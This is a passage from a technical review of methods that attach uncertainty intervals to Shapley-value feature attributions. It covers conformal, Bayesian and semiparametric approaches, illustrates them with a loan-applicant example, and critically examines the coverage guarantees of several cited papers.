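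These are rejection rates, not coverage. An irrelevant feature has a true marginal score of zero, so an interval that includes zero contains the true score. For a relevant feature, an interval can exclude zero and still miss the true score. A prior that pulls effects towards zero helps with irrelevant features but can hide real effects. In small samples, RuleSHAP failed to detect a feature with a purely nonlinear effect. The regression treats the rules as fixed once the forest has produced them, so its posterior may leave out some of the uncertainty about which rules to use. Spadaccini and colleagues call for a thorough analysis of coverage.

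They also fitted RuleSHAP to health data from 10,000 people in the Netherlands after adding four features of random noise. The intervals for all four included zero. But the model associated smoking with lower blood pressure, which they suggest may reflect a measurement error specific to smokers. Even a valid interval for the best model describes only an association in the data, and Marx and colleagues also warn against interpreting these attributions as causal.

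Computing time may limit the method to fairly small studies. On a high-performance cluster, one fit with 20,000 posterior samples took about six hours for 1,000 cases and nearly five days for 5,000. Spadaccini and colleagues drew that many samples to avoid checking convergence by hand, and they expect fewer to be enough in most applications.

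## Conformal intervals for attributions on new cases

Marx and colleagues had to simulate datasets because nobody can observe the best model's attributions, but a lender can compute a trained model's attributions for as many held-out applicants as it likes. Conformal methods rank these attributions, or the errors in approximating them, to construct an interval for the next applicant. They all assume that this applicant comes from the same population as the held-out ones. The methods differ in which quantity the interval is meant to cover, and in some cases the user could simply compute that quantity.

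| Method | What it covers | Can the user compute this for the new case? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked scores | The feature's score for another case | Yes |
| Conformal Shapley intervals | How much a group of features reduces the loss | Only once the outcome is known |
| Conformal surrogate | The score that a slow explainer would give | Yes, but slowly |
| Calibrated Explanations | The change in a calibrated prediction when a feature changes | No, because the altered case has no outcome |
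| Conformal explainer | Whether the selected features preserve the predicted class | Yes, with one run of the model |

### Two ranked scores as bounds

Theorem 5.1 of Watson and colleagues applies split conformal prediction to the scores of one feature:

1. Split the data at random into two equal halves, and fit the model on the first half.
2. Compute the feature's score for each of the m cases in the second half, and sort the scores.
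3. Use the score at rank (α/2)(m + 1) as the lower bound and the score at rank (1 − α/2)(m + 1) as the upper bound.

With 199 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the bounds are the 10th and the 190th smallest scores. A new case's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 200 positions among the 199 scores. Of these positions, 180 lie between the two bounds, so the coverage is exactly 90 per cent if there are no ties. This is an average over calibration sets, and the coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

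The ranks are usually not whole numbers, and the theorem as printed rounds both up. With 100 scores, the ranks 5.05 and 95.95 become 6 and 96. Only 90 of the 101 positions then lie between the bounds, so the coverage is 89.1 per cent, below the intended 90. Rounding the lower rank down to 5 gives 91 positions and 90.1 per cent. The error is smaller than 1/(m + 1), so it matters little in a large sample, but implementations should round the lower rank down. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct rounding for a two-sided conformal interval. With correct rounding, a 90 per cent range needs at least 19 scores.

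### What the range says about a feature

The range covers the score that the same procedure would compute for another case from the same population. It isn't an error bar on this applicant's score, which the lender can compute directly from the file. If the range for the missed payment runs from −0.10 to 0.30 bits and this applicant scores 0.25, the lender can't tell from the range how accurate the 0.25 is.

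Comparing a new attribution score with the calibration scores can show that it is unusual. If only two of the 199 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the one-sided p-value is 3/200, or 0.015. A lender could use this to flag files in which one feature has an exceptional effect. But with ten features and a 90 per cent range for each, an ordinary applicant will on average have one score outside its range.

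Watson and colleagues propose the ranges mainly for feature selection, where the user wants to know whether a feature's scores concentrate around zero. Checking whether the range contains zero is a poor test of this. Suppose a feature scores +5 or −5 at random. Its range, −5 to 5, contains zero, but the feature matters in every case.

Most intervals will contain zero. Under conditional sampling, every subset's value has the same average over the population, so each feature's attributions average zero. This holds for both the expected prediction and the averaged entropy, and also under marginal sampling if the features are independent. A 90 per cent interval excludes zero only if at least roughly 95 per cent of the attributions have the same sign.

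The coverage experiment shows that the width is more informative. Watson and colleagues computed 90 per cent ranges on their modified Friedman benchmark, where the relevant features are known, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The table gives the ranges for four of the ten features.

| Feature | What it determines | Scores for the mean | Scores for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X9 | Mean | −4.59 to 4.13 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
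| X8 | Mean | −1.28 to 2.29 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| X2 | Variance | −0.14 to 0.13 | −0.41 to 0.59 |
| X3 | Variance | −0.07 to 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.30 |

All 20 ranges in the experiment contain zero, including the ten for relevant features. The narrowest range for a relevant feature is 13 times as wide as the widest range for an irrelevant one in the mean model, and about three times as wide in the variance model. A user with real data doesn't know in advance which features are relevant, and the paper leaves what counts as narrow to context.

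A narrow range around zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge. If a past bankruptcy scores +5 for the 2 per cent of applicants who have one and 0 for everyone else, the range will almost always run from 0 to 0. A lender who therefore dropped the feature would lose the most important fact about those applicants. The method also needs features that mean the same thing in every case, so it is unsuitable for individual pixels.

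Coverage in the experiment was between 89.5 and 90.4 per cent for every feature in both models. This confirms that the software works, but it doesn't measure the quality of the attributions, because the rank argument holds for any scoring rule. Random numbers in place of Shapley values would have given the same coverage. A range for the true entropy scores would also have to allow for errors in the fitted uncertainty estimator, in filling in unknown features and in sampling the subsets. The finite-sample guarantee doesn't cover these errors. Watson and colleagues rely instead on the estimators converging with more data.

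### Scores that depend on an unknown outcome

An interval is more useful when the user can't compute the score. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, study such a case. They attribute predictive performance to modalities, which are groups of features from one source, such as a type of brain scan. The worth of a set S of modalities is the reduction in loss on a case with features x and outcome y:

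v(S) = loss(y, baseline) − loss(y, μ_S(x_S))

Here μ_S is a model trained with only the modalities in S, and the baseline uses none. Like LossSHAP, these scores require the true outcome, which nobody knows yet for a new case.

Suppose a lender uses one modality, an applicant's bank statements, to predict how much the applicant will leave unpaid, in thousands of dollars above or below average. It predicts 0 without the statements and 1 with them. Under squared loss, the statements' score is y² − (y − 1)², or 2y − 1, where y is the actual amount on the same scale. If y is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so its 90 per cent interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3.

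The interval's width comes from the randomness of this borrower's outcome, not from doubt about the value of bank statements. The interval would be just as wide if the lender knew the true distribution of y, so more data wouldn't narrow it. The lower bound would be positive only if the statements moved the prediction by more than 3.29 standard deviations of the outcome.

Chandy and colleagues also let the interval vary with the input:

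1. Train a model for every subset of modalities on the first half of the data.
2. Compute each modality's score for every case in the second half, where the outcomes are known.
3. Fit two functions of the input, one for a low quantile of the scores and one for a high quantile.
4. Evaluate both functions at the new case.

Step 3 uses the pinball loss, which weights underestimation and overestimation differently. For the 95 per cent quantile, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so the best fit lies above 95 per cent of the scores. The functions combine a linear part with a flexible smooth part, and a penalty on both keeps them from following individual cases too closely. To select up to q modalities, the method uses the quantiles α/(2q) and 1 − α/(2q), which are 0.01 and 0.99 for α = 0.1 and q = 5.

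The guarantee requires fitting the quantiles to the new case as well as the calibration cases, so that all the cases are handled alike. The new case's score is unknown, and the printed algorithm doesn't specify how to fill it in. In principle, the user can try each possible score, refit the quantiles and keep the scores that fall between them. If the software fits only the calibration cases, the guarantee doesn't apply exactly.

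### Coverage for reweighted populations

Lemma 1 of Chandy and colleagues adapts a 2025 result by Gibbs and colleagues. It applies to populations in which some inputs are more common than in the calibration data, but the outcome depends on the input in the same way. A weight function f(x) describes how much more or less common each input is. If f is 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for everyone else, coverage under f is the coverage among the self-employed. The lemma holds for every nonnegative f in the same class as the quantile functions, so it applies to a sharp distinction between two groups, like this one, only if the user adds that distinction to the class.

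The bound on the coverage is 1 − α minus a term that comes from the penalty. A simple case shows how large this term can be. Suppose the two quantile functions are constants, b_low and b_high, with a penalty of λb² on each. Minimising the pinball loss plus the penalty at quantile level τ gives

F(b) = τ − 2λb

where F(b) is the share of scores below b. The coverage, F(b_high) − F(b_low), is then

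1 − α − 2λ(b_high − b_low)

With α = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and an interval 3 units wide, coverage is 84 per cent instead of 90. The shortfall also depends on the units of the loss, because multiplying all scores by 100 has the same effect on coverage as multiplying λ by 100.

Chandy and colleagues describe their guarantee as strictly stronger than the marginal guarantee of Watson and colleagues. It covers more populations, but the example shows that a penalty can push even marginal coverage, which corresponds to a constant f, below 1 − α. Watson and colleagues' theorem has no such shortfall when the lower rank is rounded down. The newer guarantee would imply marginal coverage for its own scores if the class included constants and the method left them unpenalised.

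The two guarantees also concern different quantities, so neither implies the other. For a fixed model and an explainer without sampling noise, the input determines the score of Watson and colleagues. We can therefore compute the score for any known input, and an interval containing only that number covers it with certainty. Coverage conditional on the input is difficult for the loss-based scores only because the outcome is still unknown.

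### Selecting modalities

The selection rule of Chandy and colleagues picks the modalities with the highest upper quantiles, as long as these are positive. This favours modalities with uncertain contributions. For example, a modality that reduces the loss by 1 on average, with an upper quantile of 4.3, ranks above one that reduces it by 2 on average, with an upper quantile of 3.6.

A theorem for classification bounds how much worse the selected set can be than the best set of the same maximum size. The bound includes a term 2κ√(B/λ₁) for each modality, where κ depends on the smoothing method, B bounds the achievable reduction in loss and λ₁ is the penalty on the smooth part. The experiment on handwritten digits used λ₁ = 0.01. With ten classes, perfect predictions can reduce the average log loss by at most 2.3 nats, so with κ = 1 this term alone permits a gap of 30 nats per modality. A larger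 penalty would tighten the bound but could reduce the coverage further.

The evidence for the selection rule therefore has to come from the experiments. On simulated data with ten modalities, the rule came close to the full model's accuracy while using far fewer modalities. For the digits, each of nine image patches was a modality, and Chandy and colleagues report strong accuracy even with a single patch per image. The rule selected the central patch most often. But it used a summary of the whole image to select the patch, so the other eight patches helped to pick the one on which the classifier would probably do well.

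The third experiment avoids this problem. It predicted cognitive performance for 557 people from three measurements of Alzheimer's disease: amyloid and tau (two proteins) and the thickness of the cortex on MRI. The quantile functions depended only on age, sex, education, genotype and diagnosis, which a clinic can know before ordering a scan. Accuracy improved quickly up to two measurements and then levelled off or fell slightly.

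The p-values from this experiment are hard to trust. For each subgroup, Chandy and colleagues set one characteristic of every calibration case to the subgroup's value, evaluated the fitted median function on each case, and used a t-test to check whether the average was above zero. The spread of these values shows how much the function varies between people, not how uncertain the function itself is. If the fitted median score lay between 0.009 and 0.011 for everyone, the p-value would be practically zero, even if a new sample would have produced a quite different function.

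The test is also one-sided, so a p-value of 1.00 means the fitted medians are clearly negative on average. The results table has 14 such values out of 36, including all three modalities for people with mild cognitive impairment. Chandy and colleagues treat these as non-significant and offer clinical explanations. But a negative median doesn't show that a scan is useless, because they found that the scores were skewed to the right. With that skew, a scan can help greatly for a few people even if it slightly misleads the model for most.

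Chandy and colleagues don't report how often the intervals contained the true scores in any of the three experiments. They knew the outcomes of the test cases, so they could have computed those scores and counted how many fell inside the intervals. Without this check, we don't know how much the penalty reduces coverage in practice.

### Predicting what a slow explainer would return

Some explainers take too long for a system that has to respond at once. Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, train a cheap regression model to predict the scores that a slow explainer would give, and put conformal intervals around these predictions. In its basic form, the method works like this:

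1. Run the slow explainer on a set of training cases, and fit the regression model to its scores.
2. Run both on separate calibration cases, and record the absolute difference for each feature.
3. For a new case, report the fast score plus or minus the appropriate ranked difference.

If the lender has 99 calibration cases and the 90th smallest difference for the missed payment is 0.02, a fast score of 0.16 gets the interval 0.14 to 0.18. Intervals built this way contain the score the slow explainer would have returned with at least 90 per cent probability, on average over cases.

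Here the slow explainer's output is treated as the truth. If LIME consistently gives too much weight to the wrong features, an accurate surrogate will reproduce the mistake and give it a narrow interval. If KernelSHAP runs with only 100 perturbations, the intervals must also cover its sampling noise, so they will be wider than the surrogate's error in predicting exact Shapley values. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest comparing approximation methods by the width of their intervals. The comparison is fair only if all the methods approximate the same explainer, because an explainer that gives every applicant the same scores would be the easiest to approximate.

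In their 2024 paper on judging approximate Shapley values, Alkhatib and colleagues predict a single similarity for the whole explanation and estimate how hard it is to approximate, so that easier cases can get narrower intervals. The user can reject an explanation with a low predicted similarity and run the slow method instead. The error rate can be higher among the accepted explanations than overall. If the similarity falls below its predicted lower limit in 5 per cent of all cases and the user accepts half of the explanations, up to 10 per cent of the accepted ones may be below their limits.

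The approximation may also be better in some places than in others. In *GeoXCP*, Lou, Luo and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to explanations of geographic models, accounting for spatial dependence, and report reliable results in simulations and on real data. The method is related to *GeoConformal prediction* (2024), which adds geographic weights to the calibration so that the intervals can differ by location. If a surrogate's errors are typically 0.01 in cities and 0.05 in the countryside, giving more weight to nearby cases produces narrower intervals in the cities. But the weights depend on the new case's location, so, as with *ConformaDecompose*, the basic guarantee doesn't apply directly.

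Lou and colleagues attribute the uncertainty of explanations to the model and its training data. Intervals calibrated on the explanations of a single trained model can't fully capture this uncertainty.

### Calibrated Explanations

A method called Calibrated Explanations puts an interval around each feature's weight by first putting one around the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, it uses Venn-Abers calibration, which *Fast Calibrated Explanations* describes in three steps:

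1. Add the new case to the calibration data with the outcome "no", and fit a function that turns the model's scores into probabilities and never decreases. Its value for the new case is p_low.
2. Repeat this with the outcome "yes" to get p_high.
3. Report the interval from p_low to p_high, with p_high / (1 − p_low + p_high) as the single best estimate.

If an applicant's interval runs from 0.55 to 0.65, the best estimate is 0.59. A feature's weight is the difference between this estimate and the estimate for versions of the case with other values of that feature. Suppose that without the missed payment the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.36, with a best estimate of 0.33. The missed payment's weight is then 0.26, and the two intervals allow any difference from 0.19 to 0.39.

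Löfström and colleagues argue that the interval must contain the true probability because the new case's outcome is either "no" or "yes", so one of the two fits must have used the correct outcome. This shows only that one of the two probabilities is calibrated over the population, which is weaker. Suppose a model gives every applicant the same score, and 30 of 99 calibration borrowers defaulted. Adding the new case as "no" gives 30/100, and adding it as "yes" gives 31/100. The interval runs from 0.30 to 0.31 for every applicant, including one whose true probability of default is 0.05.

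The guarantee for the weights is even weaker. The altered applicant, with the same file but no missed payment, isn't a real case from the population and has no outcome, so its probability has no observed frequency to match. The interval around a weight is best read as a sign of how little calibration data there is near the two scores.

*Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to numerical outcomes with conformal predictive systems. These add the signed errors from the calibration cases to the new prediction to get a distribution of possible outcomes. The user can explain either the predicted amount or the probability that the outcome stays below a threshold, such as a loss under $5,000. The interval for the amount covers the outcome, so it includes the outcome's randomness. When a weight's interval is derived from this one, a wide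 range may only mean that losses vary a lot between similar borrowers, even if the effect of the missed payment on the prediction is clear.

*Fast Calibrated Explanations* adopts a less computationally intensive way of perturbing features from ConformaSight, a method for explaining a model's overall behaviour. The resulting method gives less detail and explains only probabilities, but it is much faster.

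### Keeping enough features to preserve the prediction

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use conformal prediction to decide how much of an explanation to show. Their method keeps the parts of an image with high attribution scores and replaces the rest with a neutral value. The aim is that the classifier still predicts the same class in, say, 95 per cent of images:

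1. For each calibration image, find the highest score threshold at which the remaining pixels still give the original class.
2. Sort these thresholds, and choose one that about 95 per cent of them reach or exceed.
3. For a new image, keep every pixel whose score is at least as high as the chosen threshold.

The proof assumes that once enough pixels are visible for the classifier to predict the original class, showing more can't change the prediction. This isn't always true. A classifier might recognise a dog from the top 10 per cent of pixels, switch to "sofa" at 30 per cent and return to "dog" at 80 per cent. Step 1 would record the threshold for 10 per cent, although a lower threshold, which shows more pixels, could give the wrong class. Recording the highest threshold below which the class never changes would fix the proof but make the regions larger.

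The experiments confirm that the guarantee can fail. Alkhatib and Lowry tested five explainers and four ways of setting the threshold on six image datasets. For playing cards, the results listed for four explainers match FastSHAP's results at four confidence levels, probably because of a copying error. The other five datasets give 100 combinations of dataset, explainer and threshold method. In 71 of these, the selected region gave the original class for fewer than 95 per cent of test images, and in 21 the rate was below 90 per cent.

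All 21 of these selected individual pixels. Methods that selected superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, stayed closer to the target. For photographs of cats and dogs, one pixel-based combination reached only 78.7 per cent on 9,312 test images, far too large a shortfall to be chance. (The printed formula for step 2 also picks a rank that is one too high, but with over 900 calibration images this costs only about a tenth of a percentage point.)

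Keeping nearly everything gives a high rate, so the size of the region matters too. FastSHAP, a network trained to output Shapley values in a single pass, usually gave the smallest regions. With superpixels and a 95 per cent target, it kept 24 per cent of the image on a dataset of animals but 95 per cent on one of flowers. On the animals, KernelSHAP kept 94.5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. It would have the same mean and standard deviation if it kept the entire image 94.5 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, in which case its scores were no use for selecting part of the image.

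The 95 per cent is also an average over images, whereas the soft-stability rate concerns the features selected for one case. A user with access to the classifier can instead run it once on the selected region to check whether the class stays the same for this image and, if it doesn't, lower the threshold until it does.

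## Checking an interval and reading it correctly

Suppose a report gives an applicant's missed payment a score of 0.16 ± 0.03. A loan officer has to know which quantity the interval covers before relying on the 0.03.

| Kind of interval | Quantity covered | What is random | Main assumptions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | This model's score for this case | The explainer's perturbations | The misfit behaves like normal noise | Retraining, new data, choice of background rows |
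| Best model | The score under the best model in a class | The data, or the true model under a prior | A valid loss bound and a complete search, or the right prior | Errors in the choice of class |
| New cases | The score for another case, or the error in approximating it | The calibration cases and the new case | Exchangeability | Coverage within subgroups, retraining |
| Population average | A feature's average importance | The sampled cases | A large sample and accurate fitted models | Differences between individual cases |

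Some ranges have no coverage probability. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a decision tree's splits fixed and ask how far its Shapley values could move if the training data had included a few more cases with unknown labels. A leaf with 20 defaults among 60 borrowers predicts 0.333. One more borrower would change that to 0.328 or 0.344, depending on the outcome. In the cautious version of the method, the range runs from the lowest to the highest Shapley value over all ways of distributing the extra cases among the leaves. The user chooses the number of extra cases, so the range measures sensitivity and has no stated probability of containing a true value.

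For a range that does come with a probability, the officer can work through these checks:

1. Identify the covered quantity and the value function behind the score.
2. If a claim involves several features, ask for joint coverage.
3. If it ranks features, ask for an interval for the difference between their scores.
4. If it concerns one person, ask how often the intervals hold for similar people and whether the population has changed.
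5. Ask how someone tested the coverage, and where the true scores came from.

### Intervals for average importance

Users often summarise a feature's role by averaging its absolute or squared Shapley values over many cases. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives confidence intervals for these averages. The method uses marginal sampling and explains the true regression function (the expected outcome for each combination of features) rather than a trained model. The intervals are for a population average, so they don't show how scores vary between people. A mean absolute score of 0.1 could come from absolute scores of 0.1 for everyone, or of 5 for 2 per cent of people and 0 for the rest.

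Averaging the absolute values of a fitted model's scores gives a biased estimate. Suppose a feature has no effect, so its true score is 0 in every case, but the fitted scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their mean absolute value is about 0.040. With 10,000 cases, the usual 95 per cent interval is 0.040 ± 0.0006, which excludes the true value of 0. Adding more cases narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias.

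Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections. For the mean squared score, they average the following quantity over pairs of cases, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′):

φ̂(X)² + 2φ̂(X) [ ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X) ] + α(X′) [ Y′ − μ̂(X′) ]

Here φ̂ is the fitted score, μ̂ is the fitted regression function, and ψ(X, X′) is the score computed from μ̂ with X′ as the only background case. The middle term corrects errors in the fitted score. If the fitted score is 0.9 and the true score is 1, squaring the fitted score gives 0.81 instead of 1. The correction adds 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on average, which reduces the error from 0.19 to 0.01. The last term uses the observed outcomes, with suitable weights α, to correct errors in μ̂.

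With these corrections, the error of the fitted scores has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. The plain average would need it to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), which Whitehouse and colleagues consider generally impossible. Because the absolute value has a kink at zero, they replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| tanh(β|φ|) and increase β with n so that the difference between the two disappears.

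The method assumes that mixed inputs could occur as real cases, which rules out the example in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The normal approximation fails for a completely irrelevant feature. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which makes the interval wider than necessary but safe. (Their printed formula takes the smaller of the estimate and the minimum, but their argument works only with the larger.) Their experiments measure the accuracy of the learned individual scores, not the coverage of the intervals.

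Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, does test coverage, for a different average based on conditional sampling. The worth of a feature subset S is

V(S) = −E[ (f(X) − v_S(X))² ]

where v_S(X) is the model's expected output when we know only the features in S. The importances add up to the variance of the model's predictions. In the loan example, this variance is 0.052, of which income accounts for 0.022 and the payment record for 0.030.

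The plain estimate is again biased, because we estimate v_S from a limited number of random draws and squaring the difference turns the sampling error into apparent importance. With 20 draws, the sum of the importances is 5 per cent too high on average. Gnasso divides the draws into two batches of ten, computes the difference from each batch, and multiplies the two differences. Their errors are independent, so they cancel on average.

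In a simulation with 500 cases and five independent features, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true importance in 91 to 96 of 100 datasets, depending on the feature. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for them fell to 73 and 68 per cent. More data made coverage worse: in a separate run, it was 76 per cent for the first feature with 500 cases and 46 per cent with 2,000.

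Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when features are nearly collinear. It could also arise because the estimator adds the features in only 30 random orders, which the printed formula doesn't vary from case to case. The first feature contributes 8.41 when it comes before the second and 0.76 when it comes after, so the estimate depends on how many orders of each kind are drawn. If each of the three folds of the data uses its own set of 30 orders, the choice of orders alone produces a standard deviation of 0.40 at every sample size. Combined with the reported standard errors, that predicts a total spread of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 cases, close to the 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46 that Gnasso observed.

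If this explanation is right, pairing each order with its reverse would remove the extra noise, because the first feature would then precede the second in exactly half the orders. Gnasso found that the number of orders made little difference, but tested this only with independent features, whose contributions in this linear model don't depend on the order. Gnasso also calls the estimator consistent because its bias vanishes, but a consistent estimator's spread should shrink too.

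### Several features at once

If an explanation gives a 95 per cent interval for each of ten features, and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten intervals contain the true values is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the errors are dependent, the probability can be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent.

Showing only the highest score doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose all ten true scores are zero and the errors are independent and normal. The interval around the highest estimate then misses zero 22 per cent of the time, because the top-ranked feature is the one with the largest upward error.

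The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error rate by the number of features. With ten features and a tolerated error rate of 5 per cent, each interval needs 99.5 per cent coverage. All ten intervals then contain their true values at least 95 per cent of the time, however their errors are related. Normal intervals become 43 per cent wider, extending 2.81 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. A two-sided range built from ranked posterior draws or calibration scores needs at least 399 draws or scores instead of 39. When the errors are strongly correlated, simulating the largest standardised error across all features gives narrower joint intervals.

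Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, extend joint coverage to everyone in a population. They study which patient characteristics change a treatment's effect and build one confidence set for a characteristic's Shapley values across all patients. The set covers a smoothed version of these values, in which each patient's value is blended with those of similar patients. They also test whether the characteristic matters for any patient, so a positive result doesn't identify which ones.

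### Ranking by differences

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether one feature outranks another. Suppose two scores are 3 and 2, each with a standard error of 1. Their 95 per cent intervals run from about 1 to 5 and from 0 to 4. The standard error of the difference depends on the correlation ρ between the two errors:

√(1² + 1² − 2ρ)

If ρ = 0.9, the difference is 1 ± 0.88, so the first score is clearly higher. If ρ = −0.9, the difference is 1 ± 3.8, so the order is unknown. The separate intervals are the same in both cases. Normal 95 per cent intervals that don't overlap establish a difference at that level, whatever the correlation.

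The errors in two features' attributions can be positively or negatively correlated. An error in the value of knowing no features shifts every feature's Shapley value by the same amount, which makes the errors positively correlated. In a linear regression on two features with a correlation of 0.9, the errors in the coefficients have a correlation of −0.9, because the data determine the coefficients' sum much better than their difference. So the ranking of two similar features is often less certain than their separate intervals suggest.

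The simplest way to get the right interval is to subtract one feature's score from the other's before computing it. With posterior draws or retrained models, the user does this within each draw or model and takes the range of the differences. For a population average, the user does it for each case.

In Gnasso's analysis of concrete strength, all eight ingredients and conditions had an importance significantly above zero after the Bonferroni correction, but that doesn't establish their order. Fine aggregate scored 12.1 and slag 10.0, with standard errors of 2.0 and 1.5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the difference is 2.1 ± 4.9, which includes zero. Fine aggregate would rank clearly above slag only if the correlation between the errors were above about 0.85.

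### Subgroups and changing populations

Average coverage can hide poor coverage in a group. If 95 per cent of all intervals contain the true value, a group that makes up a tenth of applicants could have only 50 per cent coverage, provided everyone else has full coverage. A group that makes up 5 per cent could have none. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95 per cent of patients but never for those under 25.

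Raising overall coverage to 99.5 per cent guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage for every group that makes up a tenth or more of the population, but the intervals are then usually very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for all such groups without assumptions about the data.

Exact coverage for every input is even harder, because a sample can't rule out rare exceptions. Suppose a lender has 1,000 calibration cases and wants 95 per cent coverage for one applicant's unknown outcome. Suppose also that a second population matches the real one, except that the one applicant in a million whose file is almost identical to this one always has the outcome M. A sample of 1,000 would include such a person at most 0.1 per cent of the time, so the lender would nearly always get the same data from both populations. To cover M with 95 per cent probability in the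 second population, the interval must also contain M at least 94.9 per cent of the time in the real one.

The same is true for every possible M, so the interval must be infinitely wide on average. If the quantity has limits, such as a Shapley value that must lie between −1 and 1, the interval must span at least 94.9 per cent of the possible range on average. This applies only to quantities that the lender can't compute from the file, such as an unknown outcome or the score from a slow explainer that the lender hasn't run.

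Useful guarantees therefore require assumptions or a limited set of groups. The lender can assume that the outcome changes smoothly with the features, or calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, such as salaried and self-employed applicants. Each group must have enough test cases to check its coverage. With 50 cases, an observed coverage rate near 95 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the check could easily fail to detect that the true rate is only 90 per cent.

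A change in the population breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, intervals covered 95 per cent of salaried borrowers and 70 per cent of the self-employed. If the self-employed grow from a fifth to half of all borrowers, overall coverage falls from 90 to 82.5 per cent. The lender can correct for a change in the mix by giving more weight to calibration cases from the growing group.

Reweighting doesn't help if the outcomes of similar applicants change. If a recession doubles the size of normally distributed errors, a 90 per cent interval for the unpaid amount covers only 59 per cent of outcomes. The lender has to recalibrate on recent cases, and those may take years to arrive.

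If the model and background rows stay fixed, a change in the population doesn't affect an existing applicant's score or its interval. But it changes the target of a population-average interval and may change which model is best.

### Testing the coverage

A simulation with known true scores tests coverage most directly:

1. Choose a data-generating model whose true attributions we can calculate, with correlations between the features like those in the real data.
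2. Generate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Run the whole procedure on it, including any training, and record whether each interval contains the true score.
4. Repeat this many times and compute the share of intervals that do.

If the true coverage is 95 per cent, the measured coverage has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 100 repetitions and 0.7 with 1,000. Gnasso's lowest result for independent features was 91 per cent over 100 datasets, which is therefore compatible with the 95 per cent target.

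A good result applies only to the kind of data the researcher simulated. Gnasso found poor coverage for correlated features, which a test with only independent features would have missed. Coverage was also only 80 and 88 per cent for two features whose dependence had a different form from the one the estimator assumed. A simulation should therefore include difficult cases, such as strongly correlated features and outcomes the fitted model can't represent exactly.

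A second test compares short runs of an explainer with a much longer run, whose result is treated as the true value. Slack and colleagues tested their Bayesian intervals this way. The long run must be long enough that its own error barely affects the measured coverage. If it uses four times as many samples, drawn independently, a correct 95 per cent interval appears to have 92 per cent coverage, or nearly 98 per cent if the long run includes the short run's samples. With 100 times as many samples, both effects are negligible.

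Convergence in a long run of the same explainer shows only that the explainer is self-consistent. Suppose 30 of an explainer's 50 background rows have a missed payment, although only half of all applicants do. With marginal sampling, the value of knowing the low income is then estimated at 0.44 instead of 0.40, however long the run. The short-run intervals can still have perfect coverage of the resulting scores. Repeating the comparison with new background rows would reveal the error, but it wouldn't show whether marginal sampling was the right choice.

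A third test is to train a second model on a new dataset of the same size and check how many of its scores fall inside the first model's intervals. If the estimates are normal and unbiased, about 83 per cent of the new scores fall inside correct 95 per cent intervals for the true scores. The rate is below 95 per cent because the second model's scores have errors too. A much lower rate than 83 per cent suggests that the intervals leave out some of the variation from training or from the data. An interval for one fixed model can fail this test and still be correct for that model.

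Retraining can't reveal an error that all the models share, such as the one caused by a penalty that pulls coefficients towards equal values. The new scores may then fall inside the old intervals at the expected rate even though both the scores and the intervals are far from the true scores.

### Causes and value functions

An interval can pass all these tests and still describe the wrong quantity for the user's purpose. In one of Gnasso's simulations, the model is 2x₁ + x₃, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The importance of x₂ is 1.28 under conditional sampling and 0 under marginal sampling. The conditional interval excluded zero in all 60 datasets, which is correct for that value function. But an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses x₂ would wrongly conclude that it does, and a narrower interval would make that conclusion look more certain.

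Shared information can also make an important group of features look unimportant. Morzywołek and colleagues point out that a variable that is highly correlated with many others has a Shapley value close to zero. If 20 features are nearly identical, each gets about a twentieth of their joint importance. A large study could estimate each of these small values very precisely, and a reader might wrongly dismiss all 20.

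A precise attribution isn't necessarily causal. Suppose losing a job causes both missed payments and default. Deleting a missed payment from an applicant's file lowers the model's predicted risk of default, and a marginal score can measure that effect correctly. But paying the missed instalment wouldn't bring back the job, so the real risk might stay the same. Whitehouse and colleagues mention a causal interpretation of marginal scores, but it relies on a causal graph in which the features cause the outcome, and in this example the missed payment doesn't cause the default. To find out what paying the instalment would do, the lender needs an experiment or a defensible causal model, because more data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the association.
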